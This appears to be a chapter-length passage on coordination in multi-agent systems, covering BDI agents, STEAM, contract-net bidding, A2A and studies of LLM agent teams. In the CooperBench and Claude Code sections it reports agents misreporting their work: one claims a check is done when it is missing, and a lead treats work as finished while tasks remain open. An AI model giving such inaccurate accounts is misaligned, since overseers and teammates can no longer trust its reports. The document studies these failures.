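Both theories are specifications for designers, and a program needs a way to store a commitment and act on it. Programs usually do this with the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, which takes its name from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human action. *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (2021) credits Rao and Georgeff with the abstract interpreter on which current BDI systems are based. The Procedural Reasoning System was an early BDI system, according to *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025).

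In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program, beliefs are stored statements about the world, desires are states the program could pursue, and intentions are the plans it is carrying out. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) notes that in most BDI systems programmers write the plans in advance, so the program only selects among them. A plan has a trigger, a context condition and a body of actions. In *Toward Campus Mail Delivery Using BDI* (2020), for example, one of a delivery robot's plans is triggered by the goal of going to a location. Its context condition is that the robot has arrived, and its body stops the motors.

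The program runs through a cycle many times. The version below combines the one in the mail-delivery paper with the algorithm in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026), applied to drone 2 in the fog:

1. Read the sensors and messages and update the beliefs. Drone 2 adds "fog on strip 2".
2. Drop intentions whose goals are achieved or that no longer apply. So far there are none.
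3. Pick an event to handle, here the new belief about fog.
4. Find the plans that this event triggers and keep those whose context condition holds. "Descend below the fog" requires that no boat is underneath, and one is. "Report the strip as unsearchable" requires a radio link, which drone 2 has.
5. Choose a plan, make it an intention and carry out one step. Drone 2 sends the report.

On a later pass, the program drops the intention to search the strip, because it no longer applies once the belief base lists the strip as unsearchable. An engineer can read the belief base and the list of intentions at any point and see why the drone left. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) write in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that symbolic approaches like this one are often more transparent and easier to verify, while machine learning usually scales better.

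Designers also have to decide how readily a program reconsiders its intentions. A drone that replans at every gust of wind won't finish its task, but it still has to replan when it meets fog. Reporting to teammates is a separate problem, because ordinary BDI agents hold only individual commitments and joint ones have to be added. If the programmer forgot the reporting plan, drone 2 would drop its intention in step 2 and fly home without telling its teammates.

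### STEAM

Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, set out to add them after a run of embarrassing failures. His group had written pilot programs for a company of up to eight attack helicopters in a military training simulator. They coordinated the pilots with special-purpose rules, such as one that made a scout tell the waiting helicopters when it had scouted the position ahead. This worked with two or three pilots. In larger exercises in 1995 and 1996, it broke down in ways that nobody had foreseen:

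- The commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position.
- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.
- One pilot processed its orders before the rest and set off by itself.
- A helicopter destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling anyone, so the company planned a needless detour around it.

Tambe's group first patched the failures one at a time, but new ones kept appearing. STEAM (a "Shell for TEAMwork") replaced the patches with 283 general rules based on joint intentions. Its central element is the team operator, a plan that belongs to the whole team or a subteam. To start one, the leader broadcasts a request and repeats it if answers are missing, and no pilot can set off until every member has confirmed. Each pilot keeps its own copy of a "team state", a record of what the team mutually believes,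 and a team operator can end only through a change to that record. A pilot that privately finds a reason to stop must therefore broadcast it first. The message also includes any information needed for the next step. For example, a pilot that spots a tank on the route sends the tank's position and direction so that the others can evade it.

STEAM also records how the team's success depends on individual roles. In an AND-combination every role is necessary, as when the river team has to search both banks. In an OR-combination one role is enough, as when any drone can keep a swimmer in view. If a necessary role fails, the members look for a substitute with the right abilities and no critical duties elsewhere. The substitute announces the change and drops its old role. If nobody qualifies, the team gives up together, so after the scout's crash the company would now fly home instead of waiting.

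Reporting everything would swamp the radio, so STEAM weighs each message. Let τ be the probability that the others do not already know a fact, *C*mt the cost of the miscoordination if they don't, and *C*c the cost of the message. If ending the operator is worth *B* to the team, silence has an expected value of *B* − τ*C*mt and a message has a value of *B* − *C*c. An agent therefore sends the message if and only if

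> τ × *C*mt > *C*c

Suppose drone 2 has abandoned its strip, and there is a 0.4 chance that the others don't know. If they don't, the team loses 30 minutes, while a message takes a minute of attention. Reporting would save an expected 0.4 × 30 = 12 minutes, far more than the minute it takes, so drone 2 should report. Silence would be better only if the chance that the others don't know were below 1 in 30. This assumes that the message arrives. If only half of the messages get through, the expected benefit falls to 6 minutes, which still justifies sending one.

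Drone 2 may also be unsure whether it has to give up the strip. Tambe adds δ, the probability that an event ends the task, and *C*n, the nuisance of a false alarm, and the condition becomes δ × τ × *C*mt > *C*c + (1 − δ) × *C*n. If the chance that the fog will stay is 0.3 and the nuisance is 5 minutes, the left side is 3.6 and the right side is 4.5, so drone 2 should not declare the strip abandoned. For such cases, STEAM has a milder message that reports a threat to the task without ending it. This removes the *C*n term, but a warning is less useful to the team than a definite report.

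STEAM used low, medium and high values rather than figures like these, and people supplied the costs. Even so, the rule made a large difference in simulation. A "cautious" team that always communicated sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the team that used the rule, and with more than six attack helicopters it could no longer run in real time on the one computer available. A "reckless" team that sent almost no messages got stuck on the way to the battle position. But in a transport mission, the reckless team succeeded with one or two messages, which suggests that the rule still allowed more messages than necessary. When Tambe delayed the transport helicopters, the reckless team failed, while the team that used the rule coped.

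All the general rules carried over from the attack mission to the transport mission, but only 38 per cent carried over to simulated football, partly because the players could not recognise when a teammate had failed. STEAM also avoids disagreement by having members follow the leader's choice, which would be a poor model for an operator who thinks the coordinating program is wrong.

### Building and losing common ground

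The value of τ depends on how much common ground the team has. People maintain common ground with small signals such as "OK" and "uh-huh", which Levesque and colleagues interpret as attempts to establish mutual beliefs and keep them from fading. Members can also build common ground by perceiving the same thing together. When Tambe let the pilots of the other helicopters overhear messages meant for the commander, they sent fewer messages of their own. They began to report landmarks they would not otherwise have mentioned when he reduced visibility.

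STEAM estimates what others know by assuming that teammates in the same place have the same senses. This works for identical simulated pilots but is risky in a mixed team. A thermal camera may easily detect a warm spot that a boat crew 20 metres away can't see, and the operator may have been looking at another screen. Designers of mixed teams should set a high τ (the probability that a teammate doesn't know a fact) unless there is evidence that the person has noticed.

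A confirmation is such evidence, but over an unreliable radio it can't make both sides certain that they share the same information. Suppose drone 2 reports that it has left its strip, and the operator confirms. She can't tell whether her confirmation arrived, so the drone would have to confirm that, and so on without end. Practical teams stop after a round or two and accept some risk. They also lose common ground without noticing, as when a drone flies out of radio range and its copy of the team state becomes outdated, or when the commander reads "assigned" on the map as "searched".

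Members may also hold conflicting information because some see better than others. In *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025) consider a case where four self-driving vehicles at a junction disagree about whether there is a pedestrian. They rank the vehicles' expertise by attributes such as distance and viewing angle. One vehicle outranks another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. If one vehicle is closer and the other has the better angle, neither outranks the other. A vehicle can then follow the majority, follow the single best-placed vehicle, or change its belief only when a chosen number of better-placed vehicles all contradict it. Saidi and colleagues find that sharing information does not always improve reliability, and the benefit depends heavily on the quality of the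 group and the rule it uses.

A ranking of team members is simple to compute, but it doesn't show how much better the best member is than the others. Suppose drone 1 reports a person and drones 2 and 3 report none. Suppose also that a person was as likely to be present as absent before the reports, and that the drones err independently. If drone 1 is right 95 per cent of the time and the others 70 per cent, the odds of a person are (0.95/0.05) × (0.30/0.70)² ≈ 3.5 to 1, or 78 per cent, so the majority is probably wrong. If the other two are right 85 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 37 per cent. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a rule that follows the best-placed drone reports a person both times. If drones 2 and 3 run the same image-recognition model, their errors are probably not independent, and their two reports provide little more evidence than one.

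### Free text and message protocols

LLM agents can coordinate without any of this machinery. One agent writes "I'll take the north bank", and another reads it and takes the south. This is an advantage over STEAM, whose pilots could exchange only the kinds of message that programmers had foreseen. But unless engineers add a check, no component verifies that the first agent searches the north bank or reports when it gives up. The agent may also lose track of its promise when the conversation exceeds the amount of text the model can process at once. Team Agent's reactions in the group chat, which led to the "bystander effect", likewise didn't commit it to doing anything.

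Message protocols give such exchanges some structure. Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. The 2025 specification standardises an "agent card", in which an agent lists its skills, its address and how to log in. It also defines formats for messages and results, and gives each task an identifier and a state, such as "submitted", "working", "input required", "completed", "failed" or "canceled".

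The final states only loosely resemble the three ways a joint commitment can end (achieved, impossible or irrelevant). "Failed" means that this attempt has ended, though another drone may still be able to search the strip. "Completed" means that the agent reports the task as finished, but the protocol does not define what counts as a searched riverbank. The status goes to the client that requested the task, which here is the coordinating program. If drone 2 failed, drone 3 would receive that information only if someone had programmed the coordinator to pass it on. A2A also deliberately treats agents as opaque, so they can work together without revealing their memory or plans. This makes it easier to connect products from different companies, but a team can follow the protocol correctly and still miss part of the bank.

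The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a consortium that wrote specifications for communication between different agents, had earlier also tried to standardise meaning. It defined an "inform" message partly by what its sender believes. An engineer can look up that belief in a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, but an LLM agent has no belief base to consult, and the reasons it gives for an action may differ from what produced it.

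*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) proposes letting the language model suggest beliefs and draft plans, while a surrounding program with explicit rules adopts, monitors and revises them. On the river, this program would record each commitment with its goal, the members who confirmed it, the conditions that end it and its expiry time. Before acting on a plan from the model to send drone 2 home, the program would require a message releasing or reassigning the strip.

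Such a record makes commitments visible and lets a program block some violations, but engineers still have to get the commitments into it. "I'll look at the north bank if the fog lifts" could be a promise, a forecast or a polite refusal, and another language model used to classify it can also be wrong. Enforcement is even harder, because a program can stop drone 2 from leaving without a report but cannot make the model recognise that the strip has become unsearchable, and the duty to inform begins with that recognition. Levesque and colleagues conceded that their theory defines a joint commitment but gives no way to tell a sincere one from a false one. For LLM agents, engineers still lack an established way to check that the recorded commitments are the ones that guide what the agent does next.

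## How a coordinating system allocates work and checks results

A record of commitments helps only if some member of the team acts on it. In the river team, the coordinating program does this. It divides the riverbank into areas, assigns each to a drone, tracks progress, checks the results, and reassigns whatever is still unsearched. It then repeats these steps, because news such as the camper at the farmhouse can change the task.

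How the program divides the work limits what it can do later. If the areas are too large, it detects late that a search has gone badly. If they are too small, the drones spend much of the night flying between areas and reporting. The parts also have to be fairly independent, which is true of three stretches of bank but not of the steps in pulling one swimmer out of the water.

### Announcing, bidding and awarding

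The drones know their own batteries and positions better than the program does, so it makes sense to ask them. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described how computers in a network can distribute tasks by negotiation. The computer that has a task to give away is its manager, and the one that carries it out is the contractor. These are temporary roles, and a contractor can become a manager by dividing its task and passing parts on. With the coordinating program as manager, the exchange would go like this:

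1. The program announces "search area A". The announcement describes the task briefly, lists what a bidder must have (such as a thermal camera), specifies what a bid should contain, and sets a deadline for bids.
2. Each idle drone checks whether it is eligible, ranks the task against others on offer, and may send a bid with its position and estimated time.
3. The program ranks the bids and awards the task. It can do so before the deadline if a bid is good enough.
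4. The drone sends interim reports if the program wants them, and a final report with the result. The program can cancel the contract at any time.

Managers choose which agents to give work to, and agents choose which managers to work for. This matters when their selection criteria differ. In Smith's simulation of a vehicle-tracking network, managers selected sensors that were spread evenly over an area, while sensors selected the nearest manager to avoid communication problems.

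An announcement may also get no bids because the drones are all busy, rank the task low, or can't do it. Smith therefore lets a manager demand an immediate answer of "busy", "low ranking" or "ineligible". If every drone is busy, the manager should wait and ask again, but if every drone is ineligible, it has to relax its requirements.

### When the cheapest bid is the wrong choice

Suppose the three drones bid the following times, in minutes, for searching areas A, B and C:

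| | Area A | Area B | Area C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Drone 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Drone 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Assigning the fastest remaining pair of drone and area each time is an obvious rule, but it doesn't always give the shortest total time. Under this rule, the program gives A to drone 1 (4 minutes), then C to drone 3 (6), which leaves B to drone 2 (9), for a total of 19. The best assignment gives B to drone 1 (5), A to drone 2 (5) and C to drone 3 (6), for a total of 16. The rule assigns drone 1 to A because it is fastest there, even though it is also the only drone that can search B quickly.

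The outcome can be worse if the program auctions the areas one at a time. In the order A, B, C, the lowest bids add up to 4 + 7 + 10 = 21. In the order B, A, C, they add up to 16, but the program can't determine in advance which order gives the lower total.

An auction with rising prices solves the problem. The mathematician Dimitri Bertsekas proposed such a procedure in 1979. Each drone adds an area's current price to its own time, bids for the area with the lowest sum, and raises that area's price by the gap to its next-best option. The prices are only bookkeeping and start at zero:

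- Drone 1 compares 4 for A with 5 for B. It takes A and raises the price of A to 1.
- For drone 2, A now costs 5 + 1 = 6, against 9 for B. It takes A from drone 1 and raises the price by 3, to 4.
- For drone 1, A now costs 4 + 4 = 8, so it takes B for 5 and raises the price of B to 3.
- Drone 3 would pay 12 for A, 10 for B and 6 for C, so it takes C.

This is the assignment that costs 16. The full procedure adds a small fixed amount to every price increase, so that drones with equally good options cannot outbid each other forever without changing the price. A program that already has the whole table can calculate the best assignment directly, so the auction is most useful when the drones have to work out the assignment among themselves.

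Engineers still have to decide what the program should minimise. Here the lowest total also gives the earliest finish, after 6 minutes instead of 9, but in other cases it causes a long delay for one area. The bids are also only estimates, so a drone that underestimates the wind is more likely to win an area and then take longer than its bid.

### Noticing a silent failure

The program makes the best assignment, and drone 2 sets off for area A. Two minutes later, it hits a cable and falls into the trees without sending a message. Drones 1 and 3 finish on time, and the map still shows A as "assigned".

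In Smith's protocol, the manager can detect that a contractor has failed and announce the task again, because it has an explicit link to that contractor. But the deadline in a task announcement applies to the bids, so the program also needs an expected finishing time for the work, and preferably a regular signal. If it waits for the final report and allows two minutes' grace, it detects the crash at minute 7. If every drone sends a signal every 10 seconds and the program reacts to three missing ones, it detects the crash after about half a minute.

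Three missing signals could also mean that drone 2 is working normally behind a hill. The program could send drone 1 closer to try to relay drone 2's messages. If it reassigns the area straight away, it needs a rule that keeps the replacement drone and drone 2 apart, such as different altitudes, in case drone 2 reappears. It should also ask for new bids, because the old table is out of date now that the other drones have moved.

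Regular signals don't reveal every silent failure. Suppose drone 2 flies its whole route with mud on its camera. Its signals arrive, its position is correct, and it reports that it found nobody. To notice this failure, the program has to check the work itself. It can compare the area covered by the images with the boundary of A, and check whether the camera shows something that should be there, such as a rescue boat's crew at a known position. The program should change A from "assigned" to "searched" on the map only after the work passes these checks.

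Checking gets harder when a contractor passes work on. If a neighbouring fire service takes over area A with its own program and drones, the river team's program may not be able to monitor them directly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers chains in which agent A delegates to B and B delegates part of the task to C. It proposes that B monitor C and vouch for the result to A. A must then be able to trust B's checking, which a trusted third party could certify. A certificate would show that the neighbouring program generally checks well, but the river team might still want to see the images.

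### A coordinator built on a language model

An LLM coordinator can follow the same cycle in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents one such system, an experimental feature of the company's programming agent, Claude Code. A user describes a job, and one session becomes the team lead. It divides the job into tasks, starts other sessions as teammates, and combines their results. The teammates can also message one another, unlike ordinary sub-agents, which mainly return results to the agent that started them.

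The team shares a task list. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and a task that depends on another stays blocked until the other is completed. The lead can assign a task, or a teammate that has finished its work can claim the next one available. A file lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same task at once. There is no bidding, so the system does not compare how well different teammates would do a task. That comparison matters less here than it does for drones, because the teammates may all run the same model and none has to travel to a task.

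Teammates do not receive the lead's conversation with the user, so the lead has to repeat any important restrictions from it in the instructions it gives them. Anthropic advises giving each teammate different files, because teammates editing the same file can overwrite each other's work.

Users can attach a script that runs whenever a teammate tries to mark a task as completed. The script can reject the change and send feedback, for example if the software's tests fail. Without such a script, "completed" may mean only that the teammate considers the task done. When a teammate is required to send the lead a plan for approval before changing anything, Claude Code approves the plan automatically on arrival, without the lead reviewing it. The system still applies its usual permission rules to the teammate's edits and commands.

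The documentation describes several failures. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it. They may also stop after an error. The lead sometimes starts doing the work itself instead of waiting for teammates, or treats the work as finished while tasks are still open. Ordinary code could catch this last mistake by counting the open tasks, so it makes sense to use code for such checks and the language model for judgements that code can't make.

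### Whether a coordinator improves the result

A coordinator uses time and computing power that a single agent could spend on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared the two approaches, and the version of April 2026 covers 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark. The five architectures are:

- Single agent: one agent does everything.
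- Independent: three agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator divides the work among three agents and checks their answers over several rounds.
- Decentralised: three agents debate with one another.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also talk to one another.

All the architectures had the same tools and prompts, and matched computing budgets. The table shows a single agent's success rate on each of the six benchmarks and the relative change in that rate when a team was used instead.

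| Benchmark and task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus: finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Workbench: office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench: command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| PlanCraft: crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

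The effect of using a team ranged from +80.8 per cent on the financial analyses to −70.0 per cent on PlanCraft, with an average close to zero (−0.3 per cent). The tasks help explain the difference. In the financial analyses, one agent could read the news, another the company's filings, and a third could assess its operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. The centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the crafting was necessary. Searching three riverbanks is more like the financial task, and guiding one boat through a narrow channel is more like PlanCraft.

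Central checking seems to reduce the extra computational work that results from coordination failures between agents. Kim and colleagues estimate this work from the text the agents generated as they worked, using a measure called trace-level error amplification. They report 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, with the single agent set at 1. These figures do not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

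For failed tasks, the study gives a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.3 between teams and single agents. Overall success rates were 46.6 per cent for the single agent, 46.3 for centralised teams and 37.0 for independent teams, so independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as the single agent and centralised teams failed about equally often. The larger figures are also hard to interpret, because independent agents exchange no messages and, in the study's classification of errors, have no coordination failures. The differences in success rates are better evidence for central checking, but centralised teams needed about 28 turns of reasoning per task to do about as well as the single agent did in 7.

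The researchers also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but its coefficient is significant in the basic regression (*p* = 0.004) and not after an adjustment for the data coming from only six benchmarks (*p* = 0.105). Terminal-Bench also shows that a coordinator does not always help when the single-agent score is low.

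Their regression is better at ranking architectures than at predicting success rates. It explains about 37 per cent of the variation in cross-validation (*R*² = 0.373). A much simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add little. The full version correctly identified the best architecture for 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing. But for each of three newer models, it predicted that the hybrid architecture would do best, and another architecture did better.

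The nine models in the main study were GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Their makers have since released stronger models. If the rule of thumb is right, a single agent may now be able to handle a task that needed a team in this study. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks per combination, and none of the benchmarks involved robots or people.

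Other comparisons may not measure coordination. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, draw on an earlier argument that a team often has more tools or longer texts to work with than the single agent it is compared with. Any advantage could then come from the additional information. They held the model, tools and prompt template constant while five architectures forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference between any two architectures. On current evidence, engineers should test a single agent first and add a coordinator only if the coordinated system does better on the same task with the same information.

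### Machines that assign work to people

Few experiments have a machine manage people, as the coordinating program does when it gives work to the operator. The best-known are by Matthew Gombolay and colleagues, who studied small assembly teams. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2015), participants worked with a robot and a human assistant to fetch and assemble parts. The participant assigned all the tasks in one condition, the robot assigned them all in another, and in a third the participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. The robot allocated work more efficiently than the participants did, whether it made some or all of the assignments, and people preferred to hand over control to it. When people assigned the work on a team that included a robot, they tended to take on a disproportionate share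 themselves.

Participants probably had this preference because scheduling is tedious and the robot did it well. The better results in *Human Tool*, where an agent planned the work, are consistent with this. But participants in an experiment give up control only briefly and can leave. They don't have to worry that the schedule will wear them out over months or that an employer will use it to judge them, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of what workers would accept in a permanent job.

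People also lose track of the work. A later study by Gombolay and colleagues, *Computational Design of Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming that Considers Human Factors* (2017), found that participants were less aware of what their team was doing when the robot had more control over the schedule. On the river, an operator who judges one image after another may be fast and accurate but not know why drone 3 is over the island. That makes her less likely to notice if the program makes a bad assignment.

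A program can also assign work badly because it doesn't understand the organisation, as Team Agent did with the vice-president. The Contract Net has a useful safeguard, which lets a contractor refuse a task that a manager assigns it directly and state its reason. An operator should have the same option, with answers such as "busy" or "not my job", and the program should then have to find someone else. The program could also attach a short reason to each assignment ("drone 3 is over the island because a caller heard shouting there"), which would help the operator keep track of the search. The team has to decide separately who may overrule the coordinator, which is a greater power than refusing a task.

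### The coordinator as a single point of failure

Losing drone 2 removes a third of the team's search capacity, but if the coordinating program crashes, all three drones may continue with assignments that nobody is tracking. Smith designed the Contract Net to reduce this danger. Any node can announce tasks and bid for them, so no single failure can completely block the negotiation. But if a task's manager fails, another node still has to collect the result. Claude Code's agent teams are more vulnerable to a coordinator failure because the lead is fixed and no teammate can replace it. If the user resumes an interrupted session, the lead may try to message teammates that no longer exist.

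A second program with an up-to-date copy of the task list can take over when the first stops sending signals. But a broken radio link looks the same as a crash, so both programs may end up running, with one sending drone 3 to the island and the other sending it to area B. Engineers can prevent this by letting a program assign work only while it can reach a majority of the voting members. If the two programs, the three drones and the operator's and commander's consoles each have a vote, a majority is at least four of the seven, counting the program itself. If the network splits, at most one side can have a majority. If neither does, the drones need a default, such as finishing their current area and flying to an agreed landing site.

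These measures help when the coordinator stops, but not when it keeps running and is wrong. If an error in the map causes it to shift the boundary of area B by 200 metres, the drones will still search where the task list sends them, every check will pass, and a backup with the same map will produce the same boundary. A person could compare the task list with the river itself, but the more of the search the coordinator runs, the less likely anyone is to have an independent picture of it. Engineers can build a coordinator that detects drone failures, but they still lack a reliable way for the rest of the team to detect the coordinator's errors.

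## Why teams of AI agents fail to coordinate

If drone 3 flies to the wrong strip, an engineer can search its program for the rule that sent it there. Teams of LLM agents coordinate mostly in ordinary language, so researchers have to read the agents' messages to each other to find out why a team failed. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) point out in *Beyond the Leaderboard* that communication and the overhead of coordination were central problems for multi-agent systems decades before language models. In LLM teams, the same problems arise through new mechanisms, such as roles described in ordinary language and protocols that nobody has formally verified. The evidence is still limited, as only two of the 27 papers in their review of agent failures mainly concern coordination between agents.

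### Fourteen failure modes

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) draws on 1,642 traces, or records of what the agents in a team wrote and did, from seven frameworks for building agent teams. The researchers read 150 traces closely and derived a list of 14 failure modes, called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). They then used a language model to label the full collection with these modes. Human annotators agreed closely with one another (κ = 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and the language model agreed with them somewhat less (κ = 0.77).

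The latest edition, from October 2025, divides the failures like this:

| Group | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
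| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

One of the seven frameworks, ChatDev, has agents play the staff of a software company. A user asked it for a version of the word game Wordle with a new word every day and no fixed word list, but the agents delivered a game with a fixed list. Cemri and colleagues count this as a system design failure. In an example of misalignment, a supervisor agent and a phone agent kept failing to log in to an account. The phone agent had access to the required username format but did not pass it on, and the supervisor did not ask for it. In an example of a verification failure, ChatDev's agents accepted a chess program with bugs because it compiled, without checking it against the rules of chess.

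These shares depend on which traces are sampled, and a chart of 210 traces in the same paper shows different ones. They also measure how often a failure mode appears, not how often it makes a team fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to newer models and compares failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71 per cent of failed runs and 59 per cent of successful ones. Incorrect verification appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones, and the gap was also large for Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because a team that checks a wrong answer and submits it anyway has verified it incorrectly. Still, an engineer with limited time should probably work on verification before repetition.

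The label "misalignment between agents" may also cover many failures that have little to do with misjudging a teammate. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) tried to turn each of 242 traces with this label into a clear question about what a partner knew and what the agent should therefore have done. They succeeded with 39. In one of these, a supervisor agent handled account passwords when the Spotify agent needed an access token. Ishfaq and Melo had already excluded 258 other traces because the "partner" in them only executed code.

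The finer labels are less reliable than the groups. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that several language models assigned different detailed causes to a failure when given the same runs and definitions. MAST is also based on teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep private information and finds failures that MAST does not include, such as agents never discovering that another agent has a useful capability. On the river, a neighbouring fire service might bring a drone with a loudspeaker, and the coordinating program might never learn about the loudspeaker.

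### Two programmers, one codebase

A catalogue of traces can't show how much performance agents lose by working in a team, because the traces come from different tasks and systems. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss directly with 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents add different features to the same open-source software. For example, one agent might make images editable while the other adds a backup function. The researchers confirmed that the features are compatible by writing a reference solution that implements all of them together. However, the reference solutions for the separate features conflict in 77.3 per cent of the tasks, so agents that ignore each other are likely to write conflicting code.

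A run has three steps:

1. Each agent receives only the description of its own feature. It works on its own copy of the software, where its partner can't see the changes, and may take up to 100 actions. The agents can message each other at any time.
2. A standard tool merges the two sets of changes. If it fails, a small language model tries to resolve trivial conflicts such as different indentation. If a conflict remains, both agents fail.
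3. The tests for both features run on the merged software, and the pair succeeds only if all of them pass.

Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25 per cent of the tasks. A single agent that wrote both features succeeded about twice as often. The work was the same, so the difference comes from dividing it between two agents that couldn't see each other's changes.

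The agents used up to a fifth of their steps to message each other, and the messages reduced merge conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4 per cent of runs ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5 per cent otherwise. But when Khatua and colleagues removed the message tool, the success rate did not change significantly. They attribute this to the agents agreeing on where to edit but not on what to build. In one case, two agents divided up the line numbers but never discussed the values their code should use. Two drones could likewise agree on the boundary between their strips without discussing how low to fly.

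To find the causes, the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand:

- Wrong expectations (42 per cent): an agent hears what its partner is doing but works as if it weren't happening. One agent announced that it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said where the function would go. The first agent then proceeded as though that code would not exist.
- Broken commitments (32 per cent): an agent does not do what it promised. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as done, but the check was missing from the merged software.
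- Poor communication (26 per cent): one agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer, so both carried on with assumptions that might not fit together.

The middle category is a countable form of the sincerity problem with joint commitments. Khatua and colleagues suggest that the largest category arises because developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify. That wariness is sensible with a user who may be trying to mislead the model, but a partner working on a separate copy can offer little except such claims. They did not test this hypothesis.

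Successful pairs made claims that were easier to check. They named exact line ranges, and both agents confirmed who would do what. Khatua and colleagues propose making this routine, for example by having agents paste a function's first line, which states its name and inputs, into the chat. In the Stanford University article *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, Myers also suggests checking periodically how well the code fits together. Human programmers do this all the time, and they can also look at a colleague's code. CooperBench's agents could only ask about their partner's code, so the benchmark probably overstates how much poor coordination would hurt a well-equipped team.

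In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. Some of this fall would happen even with perfect coordination if each extra agent adds a feature, as in the main experiment. If features succeed or fail independently, a rate of 68.6 per cent for two implies about 83 per cent for each, and so 57 per cent for three and 47 per cent for four. The measured rates are well below that, so coordination seems to get harder as the team grows.

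### The collaboration tax

Programming is a difficult task in itself, and a failed test may reflect both bad coordination and bad code. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, used 32 kinds of puzzle that they designed to be easy for one agent with all the information. They then split the information between two agents so that neither could solve the puzzle alone. In one maze, for instance, one agent sees the columns with the start and the other sees the columns with the goal. The tax is the difference between the two scores:

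> tax = score of one agent with all the information − score of two agents with half each

If one agent scores 0.9 and the pair scores 0.6, the tax is 0.3, or a third of the solo score. A program scores each run from 0 to 1, and the scores compared are averages over 50 runs. The single agent gets one chance to revise its answer, because the members of a pair can correct each other.

The tax was usually positive, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a negative tax on constraint puzzles, such as seating plans, which means that two copies did better than one. This can happen only because the models are imperfect, since a perfect single agent could do anything with the whole puzzle that a pair could do with the halves. All 11 models lost most on spatial puzzles like the maze and least on constraint puzzles. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score, and stronger models lost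 less.

Sun and colleagues divide a good conversation into four stages, and give an example of what goes wrong at each:

- Grounding: agents claim only what one of them was told. One Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped the rows and columns of its own map and so reported walls that weren't there. Its partner corrected some coordinates but not the walls.
- Querying: agents ask each other for specific facts. Two GPT-4o mini agents took turns announcing clues and never asked for one. They got 1 of 12 answers right.
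- Integration: agents put both halves together before they decide. A DeepSeek-V4-Pro pair agreed on the first move through a maze and ended the conversation there.
- Re-derivation: the agent that receives an answer works it out again for itself. In another maze, one DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent proposed a route and ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner had no chance to check.

About two thirds of the failed runs lacked at least two of these stages, but 13 per cent had them all, so missing stages do not explain every failure. Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the tax is not a failure of reasoning seems too strong. An agent that mixes up rows and columns has made a reasoning error, which the team then failed to catch.

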